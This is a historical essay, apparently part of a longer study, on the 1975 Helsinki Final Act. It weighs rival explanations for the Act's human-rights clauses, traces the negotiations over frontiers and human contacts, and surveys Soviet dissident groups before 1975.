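James Burnham, a philosopher and former Trotskyist who wrote a foreign-policy column for the conservative magazine *National Review*, had the most developed alternative to détente. According to the biography *James Burnham*, he called détente "a one-way street" and worried that the accords would raise Soviet prestige and make Soviet control of Eastern Europe look legitimate. He also noted that Soviet officials had barred Western journalists from watching the Soviet launch in a joint space mission two weeks before Brezhnev signed a clause on the movement of people and ideas.

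Burnham wanted the West to weaken the Soviet Union deliberately. Sempa (2000) lists the elements of Burnham's strategy, including propaganda, help for dissidents and resistance groups, and trade restrictions. Burnham also welcomed an arms race because he thought the American economy could bear the cost and the Soviet economy could not.

Francis Sempa, an attorney who writes on geopolitics, thinks the Reagan administration proved Burnham right. In a review of Morgan's book, Sempa accuses him of leaving out what happened while the West pursued détente. The Soviet Union helped North Vietnam to victory, sent Cuban and East German forces to Africa, deployed new missiles in Europe and invaded Afghanistan. It also cut Jewish emigration and kept dissidents in psychiatric wards and labour camps. Reagan then armed the Afghan rebels, worked with the Vatican to keep the Polish trade union Solidarity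 alive, and built up American forces fast enough to strain Soviet resources. Sempa adds that the United States and Saudi Arabia used oil to put pressure on the Soviet economy. The Berlin Wall opened less than a year after Reagan left office. Sempa thinks the Helsinki principles gave Western leaders polite language to cite, while geopolitics decided the outcome. He concedes in the earlier essay that no evidence shows Reagan or his advisers consciously applying Burnham's plan, so the link between the two men is a similarity in approach.

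Several parts of this case are weak. Ford had not recognised the Soviet conquests, since the signatories ruled out only forcible changes to frontiers and endorsed no annexation. Kissinger pointed out that West Germany's treaties had already settled the borders. Snyder blames the White House for never explaining this clearly and thinks the press misread the agreement.

Some of the people Ford had supposedly betrayed used the Final Act at once. Soon after the summit, the underground Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania described the conference as a game played by the powerful that had left millions bitter. In the same article, its editors quoted Principle VII at length, noted that Brezhnev had signed it, and promised to keep reporting how the Soviet Union kept its word. Robert Gates, who served on Ford's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that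 the conference "provided the spark that kindled widespread resistance to communist authority". *Book Review The Final Act* (Security and Human Rights Monitor, 2023) agrees about the effect but says that nobody foresaw it in 1975. If so, the critics' mistake was reasonable, and the negotiators deserve little credit for planning the effect.

Sempa's choice between Reagan and Helsinki is also too stark. In *The Helsinki Accords*, an essay for the conservative Vandenberg Coalition, Mitchell argues that the agreement became more relevant once Reagan, Margaret Thatcher and Pope John Paul II were in power. The Reagan administration stayed in the CSCE, and its negotiator at the Madrid meeting, Max Kampelman, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group founded by experts dissatisfied with détente. Pap relates that Kampelman had to work through the administration's internal disputes to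 reach an agreement at Madrid. Reagan's officials used a forum that détente had created, and Burnham's own plan had called for helping dissidents.

Will's complaint still holds after these replies, though it applies more to Kissinger's style of détente than to détente in general. Carter's delegation named Soviet prisoners at Belgrade while his government was still negotiating arms limits with Moscow. Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident whom the Soviet authorities had released from prison two months earlier, said in his *Statement to the U. S. Helsinki Commission* (1977) that the quality of an agreement mattered less than "how far Western countries are ready to insist on" it. His position requires both an agreement and governments willing to press it.

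Timing offers one way to decide between Sempa and the defenders of Helsinki. If pressure alone produced the gains, communist governments should have eased their grip in the first half of the 1980s, when the West was most hostile. But by then the security services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc. This counts against Sempa's account, though he can answer that an arms race takes years to exhaust an economy. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied American trade benefits to emigration, is a cleaner test because Congress applied that pressure to a single human-rights question. Soviet records would be better evidence still, since they could show whether the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed prisoners and exit visas mainly alongside the cost of weapons, which would support Sempa, or alongside the next follow-up meeting, which would support Thomas.

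### An older strategy and a failing economy

In the roundtable that Diplomatizzando reposted, Niedhart argues that Morgan "tends to overrate the Final Act as a single factor", though he does not object to détente itself. Because the Western strategy of transforming the communist states was older than the conference, he calls the Final Act a catalyst "rather than an initiation", which suggests that the changes could have happened without it, but more slowly.

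The strategy he has in mind was largely West German. In 1963 Egon Bahr, an aide to Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement", the idea that communist rule would soften if the West stopped threatening it and built up trade and contact. Brandt took this idea into government in 1969, and German historians have since traced the origins of the CSCE to it. On this view, which Niedhart sums up as "there was no finality in the Final Act", nobody can isolate a "Helsinki effect", because the West German treaties, the superpower talks and the conference all belonged to one process that continued after 1975.

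Niedhart also argues that money mattered. He doubts that Gorbachev was thinking of Helsinki when he and Reagan signed the 1987 treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles. A weak economy and an expensive empire seem to him likelier motives. In 1990 the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, negotiated the terms of German reunification knowing how badly the Soviet government needed the money he could offer. Niedhart writes that those talks ended up as "a matter of cash". Jonathan Hunt, another contributor to the roundtable, adds that Eastern European governments had borrowed from the West to modernise their industries, and that the steep rise in American interest rates around 1980 left them at the mercy of the banks.

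Brandt wanted to relax tension in order to bring about change. If his strategy produced the gains, then détente did lead to them, and the Final Act was one of its instruments. The claim about money is a stronger challenge to the case for détente, because a government close to bankruptcy might have accepted Western terms in the late 1980s whatever its predecessors had signed in 1975.

Even then, détente had affected the size of the debt and the income available to pay it. Western banks lent heavily to the East because relations had improved. The improvement also brought the Soviet Union a profitable network of oil and gas pipelines, as Vladislav Zubok points out in his introduction to the roundtable. Trade may have both prolonged the system and made it more dependent, and nobody has a good way to measure the net effect.

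Money also does not explain what the creditors asked for. A lender can demand interest, market access or a change of foreign policy without mentioning prisoners. Western governments had a list of humanitarian requests ready because their diplomats had spent two years in Geneva writing one. Morgan reports that Gorbachev told the Politburo in private that Basket III obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio, an unlikely argument to make to colleagues if only money mattered. Bahr's strategy also had nothing like the follow-up meetings, which Snyder (2016) credits with shaping the course of the Cold War.

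Zubok points out that China is a problem for explaining the fall of communism by the spread of norms, since Chinese leaders rejected the Helsinki principles and kept power. China is just as much a problem for an economic explanation, because it was much poorer than the Soviet Union in the 1980s and its rulers opened the economy without conceding political rights. Zubok suspects that the difference lay in how Soviet leaders saw themselves. They thought of their country as European and wanted to rejoin Europe, and neither debt nor the Final Act explains that wish.

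Comparing Soviet bloc countries would help to separate the effect of debt from that of the Final Act, because their governments had all signed it but owed very different sums. Poland and Hungary, both deep in debt, loosened political controls first. Ceaușescu paid off Romania's foreign debt by imposing great hardship on the population, and he did not loosen controls. These three cases support Niedhart's argument. East Germany does not fit, since it was also heavily indebted but its leaders held out until the mass protests. Four countries are too few to settle the question, but the Final Act alone does not easily explain the pattern.

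### A change in political ideals around the world

In *The Last Utopia* (2010), Moyn argues that human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, rejecting older histories that describe a steady advance from the Enlightenment through the Universal Declaration of 1948 to the present. For a generation after 1948, he argues, people who hoped for a better world mostly looked to socialism or to national liberation from colonial rule, and the Universal Declaration had few active followers. When those larger hopes failed, human rights appealed as a cause because its goals were more modest. A campaigner could demand that a government stop torturing prisoners without having a theory of how to remake society.

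Hunt, who summarises this account in the roundtable, gives Amnesty International as its best example. Amnesty campaigned against torture and arbitrary detention under governments of every kind and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1977. The 1973 military coup in Chile had already brought many people on the Western left into the same cause. If Moyn is right, Principle VII became famous because of its timing.

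Research on Eastern Europe gives this case some support, because activists there came to human rights in several ways that did not involve the CSCE. *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, by Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, gives examples. East German Protestants took up human rights through the World Council of Churches and its campaign against racism. Polish activists compared their situation with Spain's move to democracy in the 1970s. After the Polish government suppressed Solidarity in 1981, the union replaced the official vocabulary of social and economic rights with a more civic one, partly through contact with people fighting dictatorships in Latin America.

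Defenders of Helsinki can argue that a worldwide mood does not explain why the Moscow Helsinki Group built its work around one diplomatic document. Snyder (2016) credits the group with inspiring many others to press for the agreement to be carried out. The timing also supports her view, because the group started before Carter's election and Amnesty's prize. Helsinki may therefore have helped cause the worldwide change as well as benefited from it.

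Another of Hunt's objections concerns the Soviet side. Anatoly Kovalev, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, hoped to use the conference "to reform the Soviet Union and humanize the socialist system". Hunt takes this as a sign that Soviet communism was growing milder for internal reasons, separate from the Western disillusionment that Moyn describes. He also thinks Moyn defines human rights too narrowly, because the provisions of Basket III belong to a longer liberal tradition of open societies.

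Countries outside the Helsinki process help test Moyn's account against Snyder's. In Chile and Argentina activists built strong human-rights organisations during the 1970s with no follow-up conference to address. That favours Moyn, at least for countries where churches or lawyers still had some room to act. Albania was a communist state in Europe that never signed. According to Mëhill Kaba's research in Albanian archives, which Pap summarises, its leaders stayed away out of ideological hostility and because they thought their own stability required isolation, so they evidently believed such commitments could be dangerous. No organised dissident movement grew up in Albania before 1990, yet its communist party gave up its monopoly of power that December, only about a year after its neighbours. The comparison is rough, because Albania's police were unusually harsh and its people could see what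 was happening in neighbouring countries, but it suggests that Helsinki may have mattered more to the growth of monitoring groups than to the fall of governments.

### A socialist language of human rights

Thomas, Snyder and Moyn tend to treat human rights as something that reached the communist states from outside. Richardson-Little and colleagues disagree. Marx had dismissed the rights of man as a cover for the interests of property owners, and Lenin never used the term "human rights", but communist governments gradually adopted the term after 1945.

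The Soviet bloc's engagement with human rights began at the United Nations. Its criticism of the draft Universal Declaration helped add provisions on non-discrimination, social rights and equality between the sexes. The Soviet Union and its allies still abstained on the Declaration in 1948, partly because the text gave individuals priority over the collective and left out the right of peoples to self-determination. Western writers often cite the abstention as proof of hostility, despite the bloc's contributions to the text. Over the next decade, legal scholars such as Imre Szabó in Hungary, Bernhard Graefrath in East Germany and Anatoly Movchan in the Soviet Union developed a theory that only a socialist revolution could fulfil human rights. By the 1960s the theory was orthodox, and the abstention no longer appeared in official histories.

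Communist diplomats also worked with the newly independent states of Africa and Asia to press for self-determination and social rights in the UN covenants, and the Soviet bloc was a leading supporter of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination. Richardson-Little and colleagues write that all of socialist Europe ratified the covenants between 1970 and 1975. Britain ratified them in 1976 and France in 1980. The United States did not ratify either until 1992, when it accepted only the covenant on civil and political rights.

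This history helps to explain why Brezhnev accepted Principle VII. His officials had claimed for years that socialism offered a superior form of human rights, including political freedoms, so promising to respect them did not look like a concession. It also changes the picture of the dissidents, who, according to Richardson-Little and colleagues, often turned the state's own promises against it. In Bulgaria, the Communist Party promised wider social and economic rights in return for higher productivity. When the improvements failed to appear, workers began to protest in the name of those rights. Few Soviet dissidents rejected social and economic rights, even while they demanded free assembly.

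Morgan's strongest reply is that the Soviet government ratified the covenants in 1973 to seize the moral high ground and gain leverage in the CSCE talks. Hunt names Kovalev as the official who asked for ratification. If they are right, Soviet ratification was partly a product of détente and is not evidence for a rival cause. But this does not explain the earliest ratifications, which date from 1970, two years before the preparatory talks opened. Historians would need the internal papers behind each decision to know how many governments were thinking of the conference.

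Soviet diplomats did not press for social and economic rights in Geneva, which surprises Hunt. This raises another doubt, since people who firmly held the socialist conception of rights would presumably have fought for it. Socialist rights were also of little use to citizens. The legal scholar Inga Markovits observed in 1978 that rights under state socialism were statements of policy, which the authorities tied to duties, and gave individuals no claim against the state. After 1975, by contrast, foreign governments were willing to ask about particular prisoners.

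The obvious evidence is the documents that dissidents cited before and after August 1975. If they had already been quoting their constitutions and the UN texts, and simply added the Final Act to the list, then Helsinki gave them a new audience for an existing argument. The Lithuanian *Chronicle* does not fit either account neatly. Its editors promised to report on Soviet observance of both the Universal Declaration and the Final Act, but they also complained that the authorities had never informed Lithuanian Catholics about the declaration. Two decades of socialist human-rights theory had apparently not reached them. The editors thanked God for Solzhenitsyn and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and they took nothing from the state's own vocabulary.

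Counts of such citations also have to take the audience into account. The Polish intellectuals who formed a committee to defend workers in 1976 talked with the workers about everyday problems in the factories and avoided the language of human rights. They used that language to reach several audiences at once, including the Western left and the party. The same person would naturally quote the constitution in a petition to a Central Committee and Helsinki in a letter to a Western embassy.

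## How human rights entered the text, and what was given in exchange

The diplomatic papers show that Western European and neutral diplomats did most to put the human-rights clauses into the 1975 Final Act, while the leaders of both superpowers mostly wanted the negotiations to finish quickly. Brezhnev chiefly got a summit in return for his concessions. This evidence fits poorly with the familiar story that Moscow accepted the clauses in exchange for recognition of borders, which would mean that the Soviet wish for security produced the human-rights pledge.

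### What Moscow wanted and what it already had

Hotta (2026), in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, argues that Soviet leaders wanted the conference to produce a general declaration confirming the territorial and political situation in Europe, without discussing specifics. In 1969 they suggested two subjects to their allies, a renunciation of force and better economic co-operation. Western governments proposed others, including human rights.

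The agenda had begun to widen before that. In April 1966, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko sounded out the Italian government in Rome about holding a conference. His interpreter was Anatoly Adamishin, a Soviet diplomat who later ran the working-level preparations in Moscow. In his essay *The Final Act*, Adamishin recalls that the Italians agreed at once and asked to add the word "cooperation" to a title that mentioned only security.

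By the time the drafting was well under way, the Soviet Union already had most of the recognition it wanted. West Germany had accepted the post-war borders in its 1970 treaties, the two German states had normalised their relations in the Basic Treaty of 1972, and the United States had recognised East Germany in 1974. Hotta concludes that the original Soviet aims had largely been met by then, and wonders why the Kremlin still insisted on a summit in Helsinki.

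Morgan's explanation, that Brezhnev had tied his government's legitimacy to the conference, is plausible. The Russian foreign-policy analyst Fyodor Lukyanov takes the more traditional view in *How Russia Can Learn From Helsinki* (2015), that the Soviet Union started the process to have its post-war borders and the balance of forces that came out of the war confirmed, and that it succeeded. The two views are compatible. Several governments had already conceded the borders in separate treaties, but Brezhnev wanted all of them to do so together, in public, at the highest level. He could get that only through the conference, so the other governments had something to withhold.

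### Washington's indifference and the work of the Nine

American leaders saw little value in the conference. Nixon agreed to take part only after his Moscow summit with Brezhnev in May 1972. In May 1974, Kissinger told a Syrian minister that if the conference achieved security, "it will be an accident", according to *Basket III, May–December 1974* in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States. When James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, suggested getting down to business, starting with the conference, Kissinger asked, "Is the CSCE business?", according to another volume extract in the same series.

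At times Kissinger went beyond indifference and worked against his allies. Around December 1972 a letter from Washington offered Moscow a private channel for helping the European talks along. The letter, quoted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, added that the two governments should not arrange the outcome without the other participants. In *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, a review of Morgan's book, Preston explains that Kissinger feared the Western Europeans' demands would upset the nuclear arms negotiations. When they pressed for a freer exchange of information, he complained that "our allies are getting totally obnoxious". But he had too little interest in the conference to take charge of it, which left room for governments that cared more.

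The most important of these were the nine members of the European Community, known to diplomats as the Nine: France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Denmark and Ireland. They had just begun to co-ordinate their foreign policies, and the conference was their first large test. By February 1973 a senior West German official thought that the Nine could settle NATO's positions in advance. *Deutschlandpolitik at the Conference*, Hakkarainen's archival study of West German policy, counts the separate principles on human rights and on self-determination as the Nine's main successes in the security basket. They won both headings during the preparatory talks near Helsinki.

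Richard Davy argued in a 2009 article that the Nine, with help from neutral states, resisted pressure from both Moscow and Washington and deliberately wrote an agenda for change. The article, which Zubok calls seminal in the roundtable reposted by Diplomatizzando, disputed the view of American historians who thought the West had endorsed the division of Europe and then been lucky. Kai Hebel gives the Nine the same credit in *The Helsinki Final Act*, a fiftieth-anniversary essay in Engelsberg Ideas, and names Austria and Switzerland as the most helpful neutrals. Hebel's 2025 book, *Britain, Détente, and the Helsinki CSCE*, traces what Pap describes as Britain's pivotal contribution. Pap also reports Maximilian Graf's finding that Austrian diplomats presented Western positions "in neutral clothes", which made them easier for the East to discuss.

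Western European leaders were not devoted to human rights, and much of the work fell to officials whom their capitals barely supervised. More than 400 delegates went to Geneva, where they held 2,341 official meetings, and ministers at home soon lost interest. Preston tells how Jacques Andréani, a French delegate, would send a report to Paris on Friday asking for instructions, travel home, and write the instructions himself on Monday. Young British diplomats had similar freedom. Among the politicians, Brandt and Bahr privately called the conference the "cultural pages" and took the separate talks on reducing troops in Europe more seriously. Helmut Schmidt, who succeeded Brandt as chancellor in May 1974, said that wishes expressed in Basket III would not change the Soviet constitution. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wanted to drop half of the West's demands in that basket. Davy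 and Hebel are right about the Nine if one means their delegations in Geneva more than their heads of government.

### "Inviolable" and "immutable"

The longest dispute in the security basket was over whether to rule out all changes to frontiers or only changes made by force. The Soviet Union wanted a text as close as possible to a complete ban. If the conference had declared the borders immutable, the two German states could not lawfully have united even if both had wished to.

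West Germany had accepted inviolable frontiers in its 1970 treaty with Moscow, but it also handed over a letter on German unity, saying that it still sought a peace in Europe in which the German people could regain their unity by free choice. West German officials now feared that a thirty-five-nation declaration would repeat the treaty's promise about frontiers and leave out the letter.

At the preparatory talks, Soviet diplomats asked for a separate principle on frontiers and circulated drafts that treated existing borders as irreversible. The West Germans wanted to mention frontiers only as part of the ban on using force, so that the text would plainly forbid only violent change. In April 1973 Bahr warned Kissinger that without a satisfactory result West Germany would not take part in the conference. The compromise in the Blue Book of June 1973, which did not mention peaceful change, gave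 frontiers their own principle but placed it directly after the one on force.

In October 1973 France proposed a draft of all ten principles, with a sentence allowing peaceful change inside the principle on frontiers. Soviet negotiators refused to have it there. On 5 April 1974 the drafting committee accepted a text on inviolable frontiers and wrote the sentence on peaceful change on a separate sheet of paper, to be inserted elsewhere later. Soviet diplomats had never before agreed to an explicit reference to peaceful change in a negotiated text. But the sentence's wording, which permitted changes "only in accordance with international law", alarmed the West Germans. The phrase had been harmless as part of the principle on frontiers, but on its own it looked like an extra condition, and a Soviet lawyer might argue that the rule on inviolable frontiers outweighed any agreement to alter them.

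West Germany's partners did not share this worry and were reluctant to reopen an agreed text. The West German delegation was isolated until Genscher became foreign minister. Genscher was born in Halle, by then part of East Germany, and had helped draft the letter on German unity. In June he took the matter to the American, British and French foreign ministers at a NATO meeting in Ottawa. Kissinger objected that nobody had supported the West German reservation in Geneva, but the three ministers agreed to help. At the Moscow summit a few weeks later, Gromyko told Kissinger that he could accept a reference to peaceful change in Principle I, on sovereign equality. Kissinger improvised a new sentence and showed it to Genscher near Munich on the eve of the football World Cup final.

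Negotiators then spent eight months moving the reference to international law around that sentence. All the versions allowed change by peaceful means and by agreement. Hakkarainen's account gives the differences:

| Date | Proposal | Treatment of international law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 1974 | Committee text in Geneva | Frontiers can change "only in accordance with international law" |
| 26 July 1974 | Kissinger's sentence, submitted by the United States | The reference opens the sentence, and "only" disappears |
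| September 1974 | Gromyko, in New York | "Only" returns, now before "through peaceful means" |
| October 1974 | Gromyko, in Moscow | He disowns his New York version and goes back to the April wording |
| 21 January 1975 | American fallback | The reference moves to the middle, before any mention of frontiers |
| 17 February 1975 | Gromyko, in Geneva | "Only" disappears again; frontiers "can be changed in accordance with international law" |
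| 17 March 1975 | Agreed text | The same words with a comma after "changed" |

The West Germans insisted on that comma. Without it, a change to a frontier would have to pass a legal test as well as being peaceful and agreed. With commas on both sides, the reference to international law simply states that such changes are lawful. Kissinger called these details "totally ridiculous", but he carried the proposals to Gromyko and took the blame for them so that Genscher could stay in the background.

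According to Adamishin, the Soviet side gave in because nobody could object in principle to peaceful change by agreement, and because in practice West Germany would need the consent of the Soviet Union and East Germany, which neither would ever give. He also doubts that West Germany's own allies were eager for reunification. The concession therefore seemed harmless. Moscow got roughly the promise Bonn had given it in 1970, now endorsed by all the other participants, and acknowledged in writing that the borders might change.

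### Human contacts and the price of a summit

West German officials also did much to start the Basket III text on human contacts. They had a practical reason, since the border between the two German states divided families. At the preparatory talks in February 1973, their delegate, Guido Brunner, argued that détente should make existing frontiers easier to cross without abolishing any country's social system. The Nine then secured human contacts as the first heading of Basket III, and in July West Germany submitted a draft on reuniting families.

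When the Geneva talks opened in September, the Soviet delegation wanted to start writing final texts immediately. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, the Community states preferred to discuss the substance in detail first, and the two sides took several days to reach a compromise. Each side kept to its own approach for most of the next two years.

The Soviet diplomats could not keep the subject off the agenda, so they tried to neutralise it in advance. They proposed a preamble that would make everything in Basket III subject to sovereignty, non-interference and each country's own laws. Under such a preamble, a government could have cited its own laws to refuse someone an exit visa without breaking any promise. A West German negotiator complained that the left hand was destroying what the right hand had just achieved.

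Brezhnev had no patience for such matters. In February 1974 he asked Bahr whether it was not enough, as a first step, to co-operate and not to wage war. He wanted an agreement on survival with some trade attached, and Kissinger was willing to help him get one. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Gromyko in May 1974 that the Finns had introduced the proposal the two men had discussed in Cyprus, which concerned the dispute over national laws and customs. The Nine turned it down. In Principle I of the final text, the signatories recognise each state's right to determine its own laws, but in Principle X they undertake to pay due regard to the Final Act when they exercise that right. The Soviet Union thus got a reference to domestic law, but it was placed where it did not cancel Basket III.

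The Western delegations could hold out because Brezhnev was in a hurry and they were not. He had wanted a summit in the autumn of 1973, and pressed Western leaders for one again in 1974. American officials noted, in documents published in Foreign Relations of the United States, that the bulk of the minor texts would slow the drafting and add to Moscow's frustration. The French government would not commit itself to a summit until it had satisfactory results from Geneva, and repeated this in December 1974 when Kissinger accused it of weakening. Yuri Dubinin, a senior Soviet negotiator, tried to get around this resistance by offering the British secret bilateral talks.

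The West Germans nearly gave up the advantage. Schmidt told Brezhnev in October 1974 that his only vital interest was peaceful change of frontiers, that overambitious diplomats had caused the trouble over Basket III, and that he had ordered his own delegation to stop pushing. The conference agreed the text on reuniting families on 2 December, and Bonn then considered its main humanitarian aim achieved. French officials expected little further help from Bonn.

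Others kept negotiating, and the French diplomat Jacques Chazelle privately resolved several of the remaining problems over information with Dubinin. On 20 May 1975, according to minutes in the Ford Library (1975), even Kissinger told Gromyko that the American delegation would negotiate human contacts and the rest of Basket III together, and that the speed would depend partly on Soviet flexibility. The delegates finished in July. The governments of the Nine then said publicly that they regretted not achieving more on freedom of movement, and the cautious verbs in Basket III support their assessment.

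### Borders for human rights?

Some evidence supports the familiar story that human rights entered the text in exchange for a principle on frontiers. In January 1973 Brezhnev sent similar messages to Brandt, Nixon and Pompidou, hinting that he would be flexible about the labels on the agenda if the West gave way on the list of principles. The Blue Book then contained both a separate principle on frontiers and headings on human rights and human contacts. Hakkarainen cites no document that describes this as a deal, but it looks like one. According to Adamishin, Brezhnev's advisers warned him that the West would never sign without human rights as a counterweight. Soviet hardliners complained afterwards that the country had accepted Basket III in return for things it already had.

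Early in 1973 Bahr also considered a similar exchange. He was prepared to provoke a quarrel over frontiers at the conference and then soften the West German position in return for Soviet pressure on East Germany over humanitarian problems. The foreign ministry in Bonn stopped him because it did not want to confront the Soviet Union alone.

The negotiations after the preparatory talks do not fit the story that the West made concessions on borders in exchange for human rights. As Morgan objects, the signatories never froze the borders, so the West did not give up what it is supposed to have traded. Schmidt's West German government also did nearly the reverse of making such a trade. It cared most about the frontier sentence and reduced its efforts on Basket III to get it. Soviet diplomats accepted that sentence in March 1975, but they still had to settle the rest of Basket III before Western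 leaders would come to Helsinki, so the concessions of that spring and summer secured a date for the summit.

Morgan goes too far when he writes that the West won every significant point. Preston replies that the Soviet leaders accepted Basket III only because they thought nobody could enforce it. If so, they did not believe they were conceding much, and Western leaders who agreed with them did not believe they were gaining much. The rights clauses are in the text largely because the Soviet leaders could accept them in 1975 without giving up much.

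### Why Moscow took the risk

The Final Act treats its ten principles as equal because the consensus rule let either side block the other's preferred ranking, and equality was the only arrangement both would accept. Gromyko held that other states must not interfere with a state's internal laws, and Principle VI was meant to set that limit. French diplomats insisted that the principles were equal and depended on one another, so that no government could use sovereignty to set human rights aside. Both sides also had reasons to accept the ambiguity. Preston observes that Soviet and Western negotiators alike wanted to protect national sovereignty while keeping exceptions to it, the Soviets so they could police their allies and the West so it could criticise prisons abroad.

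The calculated risk that Morgan describes, in which Brezhnev relied on sovereignty for protection, looked small in 1975. Brezhnev's government controlled the police and the newspapers, oil prices were high, and the United States had just been defeated in Vietnam. Several Eastern European governments warned Moscow against taking the risk, but they gave way because the conference mattered so much to Brezhnev. Morgan also suggests that the Soviets missed a good reply to Western demands for freedom to emigrate. They could have demanded freedom to immigrate, which no NATO government could have granted.

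Historians disagree about how well the Soviet leaders understood the danger. Von Saal (2014), in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, finds that they were certain of success and especially pleased with the confidence-building measures, and argues that they underestimated the civil-rights provisions. Adamishin rejects this because he thinks the conservatives who dominated the Politburo could not have missed so obvious a threat, and that they kept quiet because Brezhnev was the conference's patron. Yet he also writes that the hardliners' aides read the Final Act attentively only after the celebrations and were shocked, which suggests that some of the men who approved the text had not studied it.

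A few Soviet officials, among them Kovalev, the head of the Geneva delegation, wanted to use the clauses to promote reform at home. Adamishin had to get what he calls Kovalev's "liberal touches" past more orthodox officials in Moscow, including Igor Zemskov, whom Gromyko had put in charge of preparations there. Kovalev later called the supporters of the Final Act "renovationists" who helped bring the idea of human rights to the Soviet Union. The party leadership denied him election to its Central Committee because of his efforts.

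Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, is a more surprising supporter. Zubok and Morgan both write that he hoped the agreement would encourage reform. According to Zubok, he also believed that Soviet society would not be ready for such openness for at least ten years. Meanwhile, his officers were arresting people who called for it, so his hopes should not count for much in explaining the rights clauses. Kovalev's count for more, but he and Adamishin published their recollections in 1995 and 2005, when a Soviet official had good reason to remember himself as a reformer. Documents from the time show that Brezhnev hurried his delegation, and that hurry is enough to explain most of the concessions. The reformers probably made it easier for him to believe that the concessions were safe.

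### Recognition and survival

Apart from the notices of military manoeuvres, the participants in the CSCE in Geneva mainly bargained over which states, borders and principles they would publicly acknowledge. Avoiding nuclear war depended on agreements negotiated elsewhere. The superpowers discussed strategic weapons between themselves in the SALT talks, and the two alliances discussed troop numbers in separate negotiations. Nixon and Brezhnev had agreed to keep disarmament off the conference's agenda, which some other leaders resented.

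The dispute over recognising East Germany affected even the arrangements for the talks. In the OSCE's *CSCE Testimonies* (2013), Jaakko Iloniemi, the Finnish diplomat who prepared them, says he believes Finland offered in 1969 to host a conference because it needed a way to resist Soviet pressure to recognise East Germany. In November 1972 the Finns planned to seat the Federal Republic under F and the German Democratic Republic under G, which would have made East Germany look like the only Germany in the room. The day before the opening, the West German government announced that its delegates would stay away. The Finnish organisers spent the night printing name cards in French so that both delegations could sit under A for *Allemagne*.

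The arms talks affected the conference, often to the disadvantage of the rights clauses. After Ford met Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974, West German analysts concluded that the Americans were becoming more accommodating in Geneva in return for progress on strategic arms and troop reductions. Kissinger dealt with Gromyko over Basket III for the same reason. The officials most concerned with survival were often the ones trying to shorten the human-rights text, which counts against the view that survival agreements naturally lead to human rights.

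The conference at which the Western European delegations bargained still depended on earlier security agreements. Besides the Berlin settlement, Brandt required a treaty between the two German states, and Nixon held back until he had signed his arms agreements in Moscow.

Calmer relations probably also helped the Western delegates bargain well once the conference had met. In early November 1972, before the preparatory talks opened, a senior West German official, Paul Frank, told colleagues that their country's security came from NATO and that the conference alone would not provide it. Because their safety did not depend on the result, the Western delegates could let the talks drag on, and risk their collapse, over exit visas and newspapers. They could hardly have done so if the same negotiators had also been settling access to Berlin.

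## Whether the Final Act gave rise to the dissident movements

The human-rights clauses could change little until somebody used them. Thomas's account is much weaker if the dissidents would have organised without them, and many Soviet dissidents had organised before the Final Act was signed. A trial of musicians in Czechoslovakia and a wave of strikes in Poland prompted new groups to form in 1976 and 1977, and their founders made very different use of the Act.

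### Soviet dissent before 1975

From 1965, a few dozen people met in Moscow's Pushkin Square every 5 December, Soviet Constitution Day, and bared their heads to mourn the freedoms the constitution promised. In February 1966 the authorities tried the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, and other political trials followed. On 30 April 1968 activists began publishing *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed newsletter about trials and prisoners that readers copied and passed on by hand. Within six weeks Andropov (1968) had sent a copy to his superiors, complaining of its "slanderous accounts" of trials.

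The editors put Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, on freedom of opinion and expression, at the top of the first issue, under a heading about the Year for Human Rights. The United Nations had given that name to 1968, and Richardson-Little and colleagues note that the Soviet bloc took part. So seven years before Helsinki, Soviet dissidents were already citing an international campaign that their own government had joined.

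In 1969 fifteen people formed the Action Group for the Defence of Human Rights in the USSR. They included several mathematicians, a poet and a biologist. Members came from Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev, Kharkov and the Crimean Tatar exile community in Central Asia. On 20 May they wrote to the UN Commission on Human Rights about people whom Soviet courts had convicted for their opinions. According to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Appeal to UN, May ’69* (1969), staff at the UN office in Moscow refused the letter because they accepted nothing from private individuals. The signatories posted it and gave copies to foreign correspondents. The authorities eventually imprisoned eleven of the fifteen, RFE/RL (2009) reports.

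Lyudmila Alexeyeva, who typed the *Chronicle* from 1968 to 1972, later wrote a history of Soviet dissent. In the chapter that the National Security Archive hosts online as *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, she writes that the Action Group kept appealing to the UN and never received an answer.

Sakharov founded the Committee for Human Rights on 4 November 1970 with two other physicists, Andrei Tverdokhlebov and Valery Chalidze. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Committee for Human Rights, November 1970* (1970) printed its principles, which took the Universal Declaration as a guide and offered the government advice on protecting rights. The founders excluded members of political parties and promised to publicize international and Soviet legal documents on human rights. Tverdokhlebov and another physicist, Valentin Turchin, went on to lead a Soviet section of Amnesty International.

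In a report to the party's Central Committee, published by the Bukovsky Archive as *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (1976), Andropov listed these three bodies as forerunners of the Moscow Helsinki Group and boasted that the KGB had practically ended the first two. His claim that foreign intelligence services were behind the whole sequence was self-serving, but his list of organisations matches the dissidents' own accounts.

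In its 1969 letter to the UN, the Action Group protested against the trials of Alexander Ginzburg and Anatoly Marchenko and the arrest of Pyotr Grigorenko. All three men helped to found the Moscow Helsinki Group seven years later. The Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania also published a text that dated the birth of the Soviet human-rights movement to between 1960 and 1970 and traced it to the Universal Declaration. The Final Act therefore did not create Soviet dissent, and those who defend its influence need to show that it changed what the dissidents could do.

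### What Yuri Orlov saw in the text

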